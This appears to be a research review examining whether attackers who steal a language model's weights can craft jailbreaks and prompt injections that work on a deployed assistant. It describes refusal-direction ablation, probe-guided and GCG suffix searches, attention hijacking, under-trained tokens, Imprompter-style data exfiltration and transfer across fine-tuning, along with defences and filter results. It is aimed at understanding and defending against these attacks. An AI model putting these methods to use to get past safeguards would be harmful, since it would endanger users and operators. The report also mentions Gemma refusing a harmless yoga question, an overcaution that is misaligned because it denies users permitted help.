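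*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google also runs automated attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Some of the simulated attackers see only the model's final output, while others can also obtain or estimate its probabilities. The paper cites Labunets and colleagues as a reason to take the second kind seriously. Neither kind knows the user's private data or earlier conversation, so they optimise each injection over invented examples and look for injections that work in many contexts. Because neither kind has the weights either, the programme is a good model of a capable customer but a weaker model of someone who has stolen the weights.

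*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences rather than the companies' own products. For most of the defences, the developers had originally reported that attacks succeeded at rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers had also tested their defences, but mostly against fixed sets of old attacks or with too little computing power.

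The developer still has a head start. A thief who steals a model after the developer has spent months running automated attacks on it and retraining it will find many of the easy failures already fixed. Shi and colleagues report that training on adversarial examples made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably worsening its performance on other tasks.

Theft removes part of this lead. The thief gains some of the advantages that OpenAI lists, namely white-box access and the ability to generate and read the model's reasoning, but not knowledge of the defences around the model unless documents or code leaked too. The developer also keeps more computing power than most thieves have, and only the developer can change the deployed model.

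A developer's automated attacker can also develop blind spots. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studies an attacker built on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each forbidden behaviour, and training then makes it more likely to produce attacks like the ones that succeeded. The successful attacks are less varied than the full set, so the attacker's range narrows with training. A developer that trains its model against such an attacker could fix one family of failures thoroughly and miss others, which a thief using a different search might find. However, training the attacker in smaller steps prevented the narrowing. A thief who uses reinforcement learning could also run into the same problem.

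Neither company expects to find every failure. Shi and colleagues consider it intractable to list all possible attacks, and OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. So even a thief who is well behind the developer overall can find an unfixed failure in the version a ministry uses. A developer that knows about the theft can search that version harder and replace it sooner. If the theft goes unnoticed, the developer will keep planning as though outsiders had only an account.

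## What weaknesses can interpretability tools find in a stolen model?

The searches described so far make little use of what happens inside the model between the input and the reply. Interpretability researchers study this, and anyone with the weights can use their tools on a private copy. The tools might expose weaknesses that other searches miss, or make those searches faster.

### What the tools read

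A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, using the activations from the layer before. Researchers can record these activations and look for a direction, which is a fixed combination of them that rises and falls with some property of the text, such as its language or whether it asks for something harmful. They can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into many learned features, each active on only some inputs. Attention patterns record how much information the model draws from each earlier token when it processes a later one.

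The simplest way to find a direction is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Suppose a model has only two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. In this invented example they average $(3, 1)$ on harmful requests and $(1, 2)$ on harmless ones. A probe that separates the two groups might calculate

$$s = 2h_1 - h_2 - 2.5, \qquad p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

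The harmful average gives $s = 2.5$ and a probability of 0.92, while the harmless average gives $s = -2.5$ and a probability of 0.08. A request for a burglary plan with activations $(2.6, 1.2)$ gets a probability of 0.82. If added words shift the activations to $(1.5, 1.5)$, the probability falls to 0.27 and the probe classifies the request as harmless, although it still asks for a burglary plan. The probe's two weights, $(2, -1)$, form a direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

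Real probes work with thousands of activations and can be very accurate. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, paired 60 harmful requests with harmless versions that differed by a few words. On Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with a billion weights and 16 layers, their probes distinguished the two with more than 95% accuracy from the third layer on. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when it refuses. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

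### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran that test on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, they used the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find one direction that controlled refusal. Erasing this direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. In the two-number example, erasing the direction $(2, -1)$ leaves harmful and harmless requests with the same average activations, $(1, 2)$, so the model can no longer use the difference between them to decide when to refuse.

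Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights, which cost less than $5 in computation for a model with 70 billion weights. The edit did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge after the edit, compared with 79.9% before, though its score on a test of truthfulness fell by about two points. The edited version of Alibaba's Qwen 7B complied with 79% of harmful requests. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 80% without a system prompt, but with only 23% when given its standard one, which contains safety guidelines.

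Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and reports a different direction for each. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on behaviour, but erasing them left other components of refusal in place. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because all the refusals share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of each kind.

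*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two findings: Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the activations still mark the request as harmful, so a defender might be able to monitor the harmfulness signal. A single refusal direction is still a useful approximation, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses it to study two models with eight billion weights each.

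### Editing a copy is not an attack on the original

A thief who erases the refusal direction gets a copy that no longer refuses. The edit doesn't affect the ministry's assistant, which runs on its own copy of the weights. The thief can misuse the edited copy, but to attack the assistant they need an input that has a similar effect on the unedited model, and such an input may not exist. Much of the research on refusal directions, including the main results of Arditi and colleagues, concerns direct changes to a model's weights or activations and leaves open whether an input can have that effect.

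Winninger and colleagues compared two ways of moving Llama 3.2 1B's activations away from the refusal direction. In some runs they edited the activations directly, and in others they searched for added words that had the same effect. The edits produced activations unlike those of ordinary inputs, and later layers partly moved them back towards refusal. The added words produced activations much like those from a random suffix, except that they stayed away from the refusal direction. The researchers suspect that no input can produce some of the states that edits create. An attacker who finds a weakness by editing activations therefore still has to find an input that exploits it.

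### Using internal signals to find inputs

Winninger and colleagues built such a search from the token swaps that GCG uses. They scored each candidate by how strongly probes at several layers classified the request as harmless, whereas GCG scores it by how probable it makes a chosen opening to the model's reply.

| Target model | No attack | GCG | Search guided by probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 91% |
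| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 84% |

*Attack success rates. The GCG figure for Gemma counts a success in any of ten tries; a single try succeeded 20% of the time.*

The new search was also much faster than GCG. Training the probes took about 15 minutes, and each success then took less than five minutes, whereas one GCG attempt took between 35 minutes and two hours. The search was faster partly because it ran only the model's layers up to the last probe.

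These are large gains over plain gradient search, but only on models with one to three billion weights. It is also unclear whether the probes beat the best plain search, because Winninger and colleagues compared their method only with GCG, not with PAIR, which outperforms GCG on some models.

A probe's output is also an imperfect target for an attack. When the added text was long, it tended to change what the request meant, and Llama answered nearly every question about making a bomb with a recipe for a cake with an "explosion" of flavour.

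Attention patterns help explain why GCG's gibberish works. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix on one small Qwen model and found that the parts of the model that contribute most to refusal shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the effect with 1,200 GCG suffixes built on Gemma 2 2B. They optimised each suffix for a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

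The suffixes acted through the last few tokens before the reply, which are part of the standard formatting around every user's message. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked those tokens' attention to the suffix, the attacks almost always failed. Copying the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Suffixes that captured more attention tended to work on more requests, with a moderate correlation of 0.55.

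Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding to strengthen GCG, changing its score to also reward attention capture, without extra computation. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 2B, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The attack still produces ordinary text inputs, so it could threaten a deployed system, unlike an edited copy of the model.

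Attention alone isn't a reliable target, though. When Winninger and colleagues optimised for it instead of the probes' output, the success rate fell to between 14% and 34% on the two Llama models and Gemma, even with several attempts allowed.

Attacks that exploit one model's internals so precisely may not work on others. Winninger and colleagues tried the attacks built for each model on the other three, and none worked in half of the 12 pairings. The highest success rate was 33%, against the Qwen model that already complied with 12% of unmodified requests. A thief with an exact copy of the target avoids this problem, but the attacks may also work less well under a different system prompt. The researchers used the same system prompt to build and test their attacks, while a thief would have to guess the ministry's.

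Other work is more encouraging for attackers. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) also uses activations to guide the search and reports better results than its baselines, even when the target is a black box. Its method does not address defences that use text classifiers. Internal signals can also help an attacker choose which inputs to send. Tan and colleagues trained probes on a base model, and these predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned version. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open-weight models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* and found that strong jailbreaks carried over more predictably between models with similar internal representations.

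None of these experiments used the internals of a frontier model. The attacks by Ben-Tov and colleagues and Winninger and colleagues were tested on models with up to eight billion weights, and the refusal edits on models with up to 72 billion. Arditi and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to the leading proprietary models. A thief could run the same analysis on a much larger model, but it's unclear whether it would work as well. The larger model could have several backup mechanisms for refusal, or its refusal mechanism could be just as simple.

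### Under-trained tokens

One kind of weakness can be found in the weights without running the model. Developers choose a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, often using different text from the training data. As a result, some tokens, such as fragments of usernames, hardly ever appear in training, and the model never learns how to handle them. If an input contains one of these tokens, the model may misread it, make something up or produce gibberish.

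Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found these tokens by looking for characteristic patterns in the numbers that represent them, then confirmed the candidates by checking whether the model could repeat them. Every model they tested had some, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

The weights made the search much shorter. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, 191 of the 49,575 eligible tokens failed the repetition test. Testing only the 993 tokens that looked most suspicious in the weights found 175 of those 191. A customer can run the same test on a public service, but without the weights they have to test far more tokens or find the candidates in some other way.

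Land and Bartolo also applied what they had learned from open models to closed commercial ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a vocabulary with models whose weights are public, and both mishandled many of the same tokens, sometimes repeating themselves endlessly. Mistral's closed "medium" model is closer to the theft case, because an early version had leaked. The leak suggested that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, and the commercial service failed on tokens that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models.

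Weaknesses found in one model's weights also appeared in a related deployed model, but they were minor. The researchers showed that the services could not repeat certain strings, which is much less serious than making an assistant forward a mailbox. They warn that such tokens could break applications built on a model or help an attacker get past its safeguards. Changing a model's vocabulary can also remove the known cases. Some tokens that caused trouble in Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, which appears to use a different vocabulary.

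### Finding and repairing weaknesses first

Developers can use all of these tools on their own models. Land and Bartolo, who work at the language-model company Cohere, found more than 1,400 emoji tokens in the company's models that ordinary text could never produce. Google's Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported a similar problem with tokens for web-page formatting. Land and Bartolo recommend looking for under-trained tokens after small test runs, before the expensive main training begins. Operators of a deployed model can filter such tokens out of the input.

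*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) proposes a more general approach. The method is to identify the part of a model responsible for a task, generate inputs that make the model fail at that task, and trace where in that part the failure arises.

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned their finding about attention into a repair that needs no retraining. The repair weakens the strongest 1% of the connections through which a user's text can capture attention while the model runs. On a set of GCG attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two general tests dropped by at most about two percentage points. But the attacks were built against the unrepaired models. A thief who knew about the repair could add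 it to the stolen copy and search for new attacks, and the test did not measure how well the repair would work against those.

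## How similar must the stolen and the deployed system be for an attack to carry over?

How well an attack carries over depends on what the stolen copy and the deployed system have in common, which can be nearly everything or very little.

| What the attacker tests on | Example |
|---|---|
| Same weights, same surroundings | The stolen model inside an exact rebuild of the ministry's assistant |
| Same weights, other surroundings | The stolen model running on its own, without the ministry's system prompt or filters |
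| A fine-tuned relative | The commercial base model, when the ministry uses a version trained further on its own documents |
| Another model of the same family | A smaller model from the same developer |
| An unrelated model | A downloadable model from another company |

A thief usually has the same weights as the deployed system but runs them in a different setup, while researchers who attack commercial chatbots mostly start with an unrelated model. Fine-tuning raises separate problems because it changes the weights themselves.

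### When everything matches

If the weights and everything around them match, the copy and the original give every possible reply the same probability. A success rate measured on the copy is then a good estimate of the rate on the deployed system, but the attacker has to choose the right measure. Angell and colleagues distinguish between a jailbreak's strength and its success. They sample ten replies to each jailbreak, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). Strength is the average of the ten scores, and success is the highest.

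Suppose an input draws a fully harmful reply three times in ten and a refusal otherwise. Its success is 1, but its strength is only 0.3. Strength is the better guide for the thief, who can use it to work out the chance of a harmful reply in a given number of attempts. Someone who can send the ministry a single email has a 30% chance, while someone with ten more attempts has a 97% chance of at least one harmful reply ($1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$).

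Having the exact weights doesn't guarantee that a search will find an effective attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran the GCG search directly on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Across three optimised suffixes, adding the suffix raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by an average of only four percentage points.

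### The same weights in other surroundings

*Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a field test of stolen weights. The researchers attacked two commercial chatbots, Mistral's Le Chat and the Chinese service ChatGLM, whose developers had also published similar models. They used the published models to search for unreadable prompts that would make a chatbot pick out details from the user's conversation and send them to the attacker's server. They optimised each prompt on one set of conversations and tested it on 100 others. The best prompts triggered the leak in about 90% of the test conversations on the published models, and the researchers report success rates above 80% on both commercial chatbots.

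So the attacks worked almost as well on the products as in the laboratory, although the attackers did not control the products' system prompts or other settings. The result has two weaknesses as evidence about theft. First, Fu and colleagues did not know the products' weights and only inferred that they were close to the published ones. Second, the attack had little resistance to overcome on Mistral's published model, where a plain-language request for the same leak already produced a correctly formed command 86% of the time. Optimisation made the prompt unreadable and the leaked details more relevant. On ChatGLM's published model, however, a plain request for the same kind of leak never worked.

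Fu and colleagues compared whole products, so their figures don't separate the effects of each part of the system around the model. Each part could make an attack fail in a different way.

**System prompt.** The clearest measurement of a system prompt's effect comes from tests of edited weights, not of attack inputs. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 2's standard system prompt made an edited Llama 2 far less compliant, but edited Qwen models given the same prompt still complied at a high rate. How much an unknown system prompt protects the ministry may therefore depend on its model. A thief can also optimise one input over many plausible system prompts, as Fu and colleagues did over conversations.

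GCG suffixes act through the standard formatting around a message, so an operator might disrupt them by changing that formatting. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test such a change, so their work gives no estimate of its effect. Changing the format may also make the model perform worse, because the developer trained it with the original one.

**Sampling.** Operators choose how randomly the model picks each token, and an attack tuned at one setting can succeed more or less often at another. Even the setting meant to remove all randomness does not always do so. Angell and colleagues cite earlier work in which two versions of GPT-4 gave varying replies at that setting.

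Operators often store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which shifts the model's probabilities slightly. Suppose the stolen copy gives a 50.2% probability to a word that begins a compliant reply and 49.8% to one that begins a refusal. If the system always picks the likelier word, a shift of half a percentage point toward refusal reverses the outcome. An attack with a wider margin would survive that shift, and a thief can look for one by testing the copy at several levels of precision.

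**Preprocessing.** Before an email reaches the model, the system may strip its formatting, replace unusual characters or cut it short. These changes seem especially likely to break attacks made of optimised gibberish. Robey and colleagues (2023), cited by Meade and colleagues, found that many attacks are sensitive to changes in individual characters and proposed a defence based on making such changes. Preprocessing probably does less damage to attacks written in ordinary sentences.

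**Retrieved context.** Many assistants look up documents and add them to the prompt, so the attacker's paragraph may appear between texts the attacker has never seen. The closest comparison is Fu and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar conversations, which suggest that an attacker can prepare for varied context by optimising over many examples. Those tests used chatbot conversations, though, so the finding may not hold for documents such as a ministry's files.

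The software around a model can also stop an attack after the model has done what the attacker wanted. Fu and colleagues could not attack Meta's own chatbot this way because the chatbot's software removed any web address the model wrote, so they built a substitute agent around Meta's Llama 3.1. Mistral likewise stopped the leak from Le Chat by restricting how the product displays images, according to software developer Simon Willison's weblog. That protection would work equally well against someone who had Mistral's exact weights.

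### Filters that the thief did not steal

Separate filters are the part of the surroundings with the best measurements. A system with a filter on each side of the model fails only if three things happen together:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{input passes},\ \text{model complies},\ \text{output passes}).$$

An attacker can search on stolen weights for text that makes the model more likely to comply, but the deployed system's filters may then be more likely to block the prompt or the answer. Text that strongly pushes a model towards a forbidden answer can look suspicious to the input filter, and a complete forbidden answer gives the output filter more to recognise.

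*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published jailbreak methods on seven models and six filters, and measured how often an attack got past each filter on both the input and the output. This share includes attacks that the model refused, so it is an upper limit on how often an attack could have beaten the whole system.

| Target and attack | Success on the model alone | Ceiling with OpenAI's moderation service | Ceiling with Llama Guard | Ceiling with o3 as the filter |
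|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TAP | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, PAIR | 54% | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, CodeChameleon | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |

*Llama Guard is a Meta model that labels text as harmful or harmless, o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model, and CodeChameleon disguises a request as a programming task.*

TAP jailbroke Mistral's model almost every time, but its success rate would fall to 8% at most behind Llama Guard. The same filter could have stopped a far smaller share of PAIR's attacks on GPT-4o. Xin and colleagues also found that the Llama models were hard to jailbreak, but that the attacks that succeeded tended to be harder to detect. A thief who has to work hard against a robust model may therefore end up with inputs that are also better at evading the filters.

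The best protection, o3, has drawbacks that an operator may not accept. It flagged 14% of harmless prompts, compared with 6% for Llama Guard, though Xin and colleagues had chosen harmless prompts on sensitive topics, such as the history of bomb technology. It also took about seven seconds per sample, while Llama Guard took a small fraction of a second. Another filter, PromptGuard, caught nearly every attack but also flagged every harmless prompt in the test, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

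Most of these attacks were not designed to evade filters, but an attacker who knows about a filter could include it in the search. Zou and colleagues argued in 2023 that filters would offer little lasting protection. They pointed to image models, where researchers had repeatedly defeated detectors by attacking the detector and the model together, and they considered this about as easy as attacking the model alone. A joint attack requires some access to the detector, however. Llama Guard's weights are public, so a thief can run it beside the stolen model and discard every input it catches. If the ministry uses a private filter, the thief has to guess how it behaves or test it through the live system.

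Even a public filter can block many attacks that would otherwise succeed when the attacker has few attempts. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) describes a jailbreak method that succeeded 86% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B with ten queries per task. Filtering inputs with Llama Guard reduced this to 47%, and filtering outputs with it reduced it to 28%. A perplexity filter had no effect. The paper's experimental output filter, which estimates whether a reply engages with the harmful request, cut the success rate of every method tested to between 1% and 4%. Ten queries are few for someone with a private copy, though, so these figures are better evidence about outside attackers than about a thief who takes the time to make many more.

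These filters look mainly for harmful content, so they may not protect the ministry's assistant much. A sentence asking it to forward a mailbox contains nothing violent or obscene, and neither does the command the model would write in response. Filters against injected instructions also exist, but when Xin and colleagues tested two of them, PromptGuard and InjecGuard, InjecGuard missed about half of the undisguised harmful requests.

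### Transfer between different models

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that automatically optimised suffixes, added to harmful requests, could defeat the safeguards of commercial chatbots whose weights the attacker had never seen. They optimised the suffixes on two versions of the open model Vicuna, and optimised one of them on two versions of another open model, Guanaco, as well. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new harmful requests.

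| Target | Request alone | Best single suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column, which created the impression that these attacks work almost anywhere, counts a request as a success if any of the available suffixes worked. For Google's PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight replies per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any one of them worked. The paper's text gives somewhat higher figures for the two OpenAI models than its table does, including 53.6% for GPT-4.

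Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers already knew that attacks on image models transfer better between a model and its imitations. The obvious test was to make similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether attacks on those models also succeeded more often.

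Within months, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GCG suffixes built on Vicuna worked much less well on other models. Meade and colleagues then tested transfer systematically on 13 open models, rebuilding the suffixes from the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco. They used a more varied set of requests, because many of the original ones were near-duplicates, and had Llama Guard judge the replies instead of searching them for stock refusals.

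The rebuilt suffixes often worked on MPT, and sometimes on Guanaco when the search had not included it. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling, the average gain over the plain request was zero. The developers had trained all three models on preferences between better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues found that this method made models much harder to attack than fine-tuning on example answers alone. Attacks optimised on such models did not transfer reliably either. Even within the Llama 2 family, suffixes built on the 7B model failed on the 13B model, and vice versa.

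Meade and colleagues dispute Zou and colleagues' claim of universality, not their measurements. Most GCG runs did not produce a suffix that worked on most other models. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They declined to draw firm conclusions from the commercial models because OpenAI might have blocked the known suffixes, and outsiders did not know which filters and system prompts were in use. An attack on a product could fail because it did not transfer to the underlying model or because the product's filters blocked it.

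The study covers only GCG, which produces gibberish strings that may depend especially heavily on the model they were built on. Jailbreaks in readable language could carry over differently, and the next major study included many of them.

### Measuring similarity between models

Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies, including role-play, encodings and rare languages, to each of 313 harmful requests. They gave the 10,329 resulting prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Each model answered each prompt ten times, which produced about two million replies to judge.

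To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the measure would not simply reflect how the models refuse. They recorded each model's activations at the end of every prompt, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the most similar activations in that model. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the full lists of neighbouring pairs in models $A$ and $B$, their similarity is

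$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|},$$

the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on either. For example, suppose each model lists only three neighbours for a question about pasta. One lists questions about pizza, bread and soup, and the other lists pizza, bread and tennis. They share two of four different neighbours, which gives 0.5. An exact copy always scores 1, while different models in the study rarely scored above 0.5.

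Angell and colleagues then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They measured the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. No pair of highly similar models had a low value, but some dissimilar pairs also had high values, so similarity seems sufficient for good prediction but not necessary. The relation between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

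This statistic measures how well the attacker can choose attacks, not how often attacks succeed. If only ten jailbreaks in 10,000 work on the target, but they are the ten strongest on the source, then strength on the source perfectly predicts which ones work, even though the overall success rate is 0.1%. Good prediction is still very useful to a thief who can test jailbreaks privately and send only the best ones to the target.

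They also ran a test similar to the one Zou and colleagues had suggested, using open models instead of Claude and GPT-4. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the source model to imitate the target, using the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the source model's safety training, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data. They never used the target's answers to harmful requests.

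Training a Qwen model to imitate Gemma 2 27B raised their similarity the most, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of neighbours they had in common rose from about 44% to about 59%. Two other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three of these pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the target, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new ones that the researchers optimised on the imitating model with GCG. Training a smaller Llama model to imitate a larger one hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because the two were already so similar.

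Someone without the weights can therefore use distillation to build a better surrogate, by asking ordinary questions that no provider would have reason to refuse. Companies that copied American models through mass querying may already hold such surrogates, even if they made them for another purpose. The benefit is limited because a similarity of 0.42 is still far from an exact copy. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on safeguards trained into the weights, and recommend separate classifiers outside the model.

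### Reading published success rates for the theft case

Most transfer studies test attacks on a different model from the one they were built on, so they understate what a thief could do with the deployed model's exact weights. Attacks can lose much of their effectiveness when moved between models. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues built on Vicuna did not raise the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B, while a suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on Llama 2 7B itself succeeded on 84% of new requests. The two studies used different judges and requests, which probably explains part of this gap.

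Zou and colleagues found that their attack's success on commercial models rose during the first half of the optimisation, then fell as the adversarial suffix became too specialised to the models they were optimising on. An attacker with only a surrogate therefore has to stop early or spread the search over several models, while one who holds the target's own weights can keep optimising.

Some published success rates count an attack as successful if any of several tries works. A thief can make those tries privately on the stolen model and send only the one that worked to the deployed system. If the thief's setup matches the deployed system closely enough, the published rate becomes the thief's success rate for a single visible attempt.

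Tests on bare models overstate how well an attack would work on the deployed system, because they leave out everything the thief didn't steal. Adding one filter cut the success rate from 98% to at most 8%, a larger difference than many of those between attack methods. These tests also tend to use the model's standard format and a known system prompt.

The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. Where an operator adds little protection, as Mistral did before it restricted images in Le Chat, the success rate of an attack built on nearly the same weights may fall by only about ten percentage points. Against a good private filter, the same attack could fail almost every time, even if the attacker had the exact weights. A developer could measure this drop by building attacks on its bare model and running them against its product with every filter on. Outside researchers can rarely do this, because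 they lack either the product's weights or control over its filters.

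## Do fine-tuning and model updates stop attacks built on the stolen version?

The stolen weights may also differ from the ones in service. The ministry may have fine-tuned its assistant on its own documents, the developer may have retrained the model to refuse more reliably, or a newly trained model may have replaced it. How much the deployed model still resembles the stolen one depends heavily on which of these changes was made.

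### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little. *Decepticon* (Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured the changes in language models downloaded from public collections. In its examples, about half of the weights moved by less than 0.002 and most by less than 0.01, although the weights of the tested models spanned a range of at least 1.74. A fine-tuned model differed at least 20 times more from another base model with the same architecture than from its own base model. Nine versions of one base model, each fine-tuned for a different task, were nearly identical except in their last layer. Developers keep the changes small because heavier training can make a model forget what it learned before.

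Those models are from the generation of BERT, a small language model by current standards. Similar weights also don't guarantee similar failures, because many tiny changes can add up, as the pixel changes in the lorry photograph did. Finding out whether the attacks still work requires running them.

### Attacks carried over from a base model

Tan and colleagues tested this on eight open chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics), producing 40 target models. The base models had already been safety-trained, as a stolen commercial model would have been. The simulated attacker had the base model's weights and knew that the target was derived from that model, but knew nothing about the fine-tuning data and never queried the target. An attack counted as successful only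 if it worked on both the base model and the target.

Strings that GCG built on the base Llama 2 7B model succeeded for 24.4% of harmful requests when used against its fine-tuned versions. Running GCG directly on those versions succeeded for 47.4%. The researchers' method, which uses probes to guide the search, reached 69.6% without using the fine-tuned versions to build its strings.

| Base model | GCG on the base | GCG, carried over | GCG on the target itself | Probe-guided, on the base | Probe-guided, carried over |
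|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24% | 47% | 87% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9% | 30% | 82% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12% | 35% | 96% | 76% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17% | 44% | 100% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 18% | 48% | 92% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 59% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 67% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 40% | 70% | 99% | 86% |

*Attack success rates. Figures for the targets are averages over five fine-tuned versions.*

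Fine-tuning made attack strings found on the base models less reliable, but it did not make the models harder to attack, since GCG did about as well when run on the fine-tuned models as on their base models. The share of working attacks that survived fine-tuning was 36% to 56% for GCG and 67% to 89% for the probe-guided method, calculated by dividing the carried-over success rate by the rate on the base model.

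The probe-guided method does better because it predicts which attacks will survive fine-tuning. The attacker makes practice models by fine-tuning the base model for a few unrelated tasks, and records which jailbreaks still work on them. The attacker then trains a linear probe to predict survival from the base model's activations alone. For Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time from roughly the fifteenth layer on. They remained accurate even when the target was the mathematics version and the probes had learned only from versions trained on other tasks. Finally, the attacker searches for added text that moves the activations towards both success on the base model and survival after fine-tuning. The method needs few practice models. Against one version of Llama 2 7B, its success rate was 59% with one practice model and 67% with three.

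These success rates are somewhat inflated. A language model judged the replies. Two people then read 50 of the replies it had counted as successes against one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 engaged with the request but were vague. If that sample is typical, the 69% success rate against that version would fall to about 51%.

The attacker did not always need the target's own base model. Tan and colleagues also tried probe-guided attacks on models fine-tuned from other bases, and many of these pairings had success rates above 60%. The target's own base usually worked best, and attacks built on Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37% against models fine-tuned from other bases. Still, for models of this size, an attacker with a good search method and a downloadable model may not gain much from stealing the exact base.

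Having the base model's weights helped a lot compared with having only an ordinary account. The probe-guided method, which used the base weights and queries to the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B models, succeeded 75% to 85% of the time. On the same models, PAIR and TAP, which need only an account, succeeded 0% and at most 5% of the time, respectively. Both do much better against other models, so the gap is probably larger here than it would be elsewhere.

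### Light updates and safety retraining

Operators change models in other ways too. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which had about 0.06% as many weights as the model in tests by Tan and colleagues. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give answers that get high scores from a second model, which has learned people's preferences. Tan and colleagues measured how often probe-guided attacks from the base model still worked after each of these changes, and also tried three kinds of extra safety training.

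| Change to the model | Average success of carried-over attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75% to 76% |
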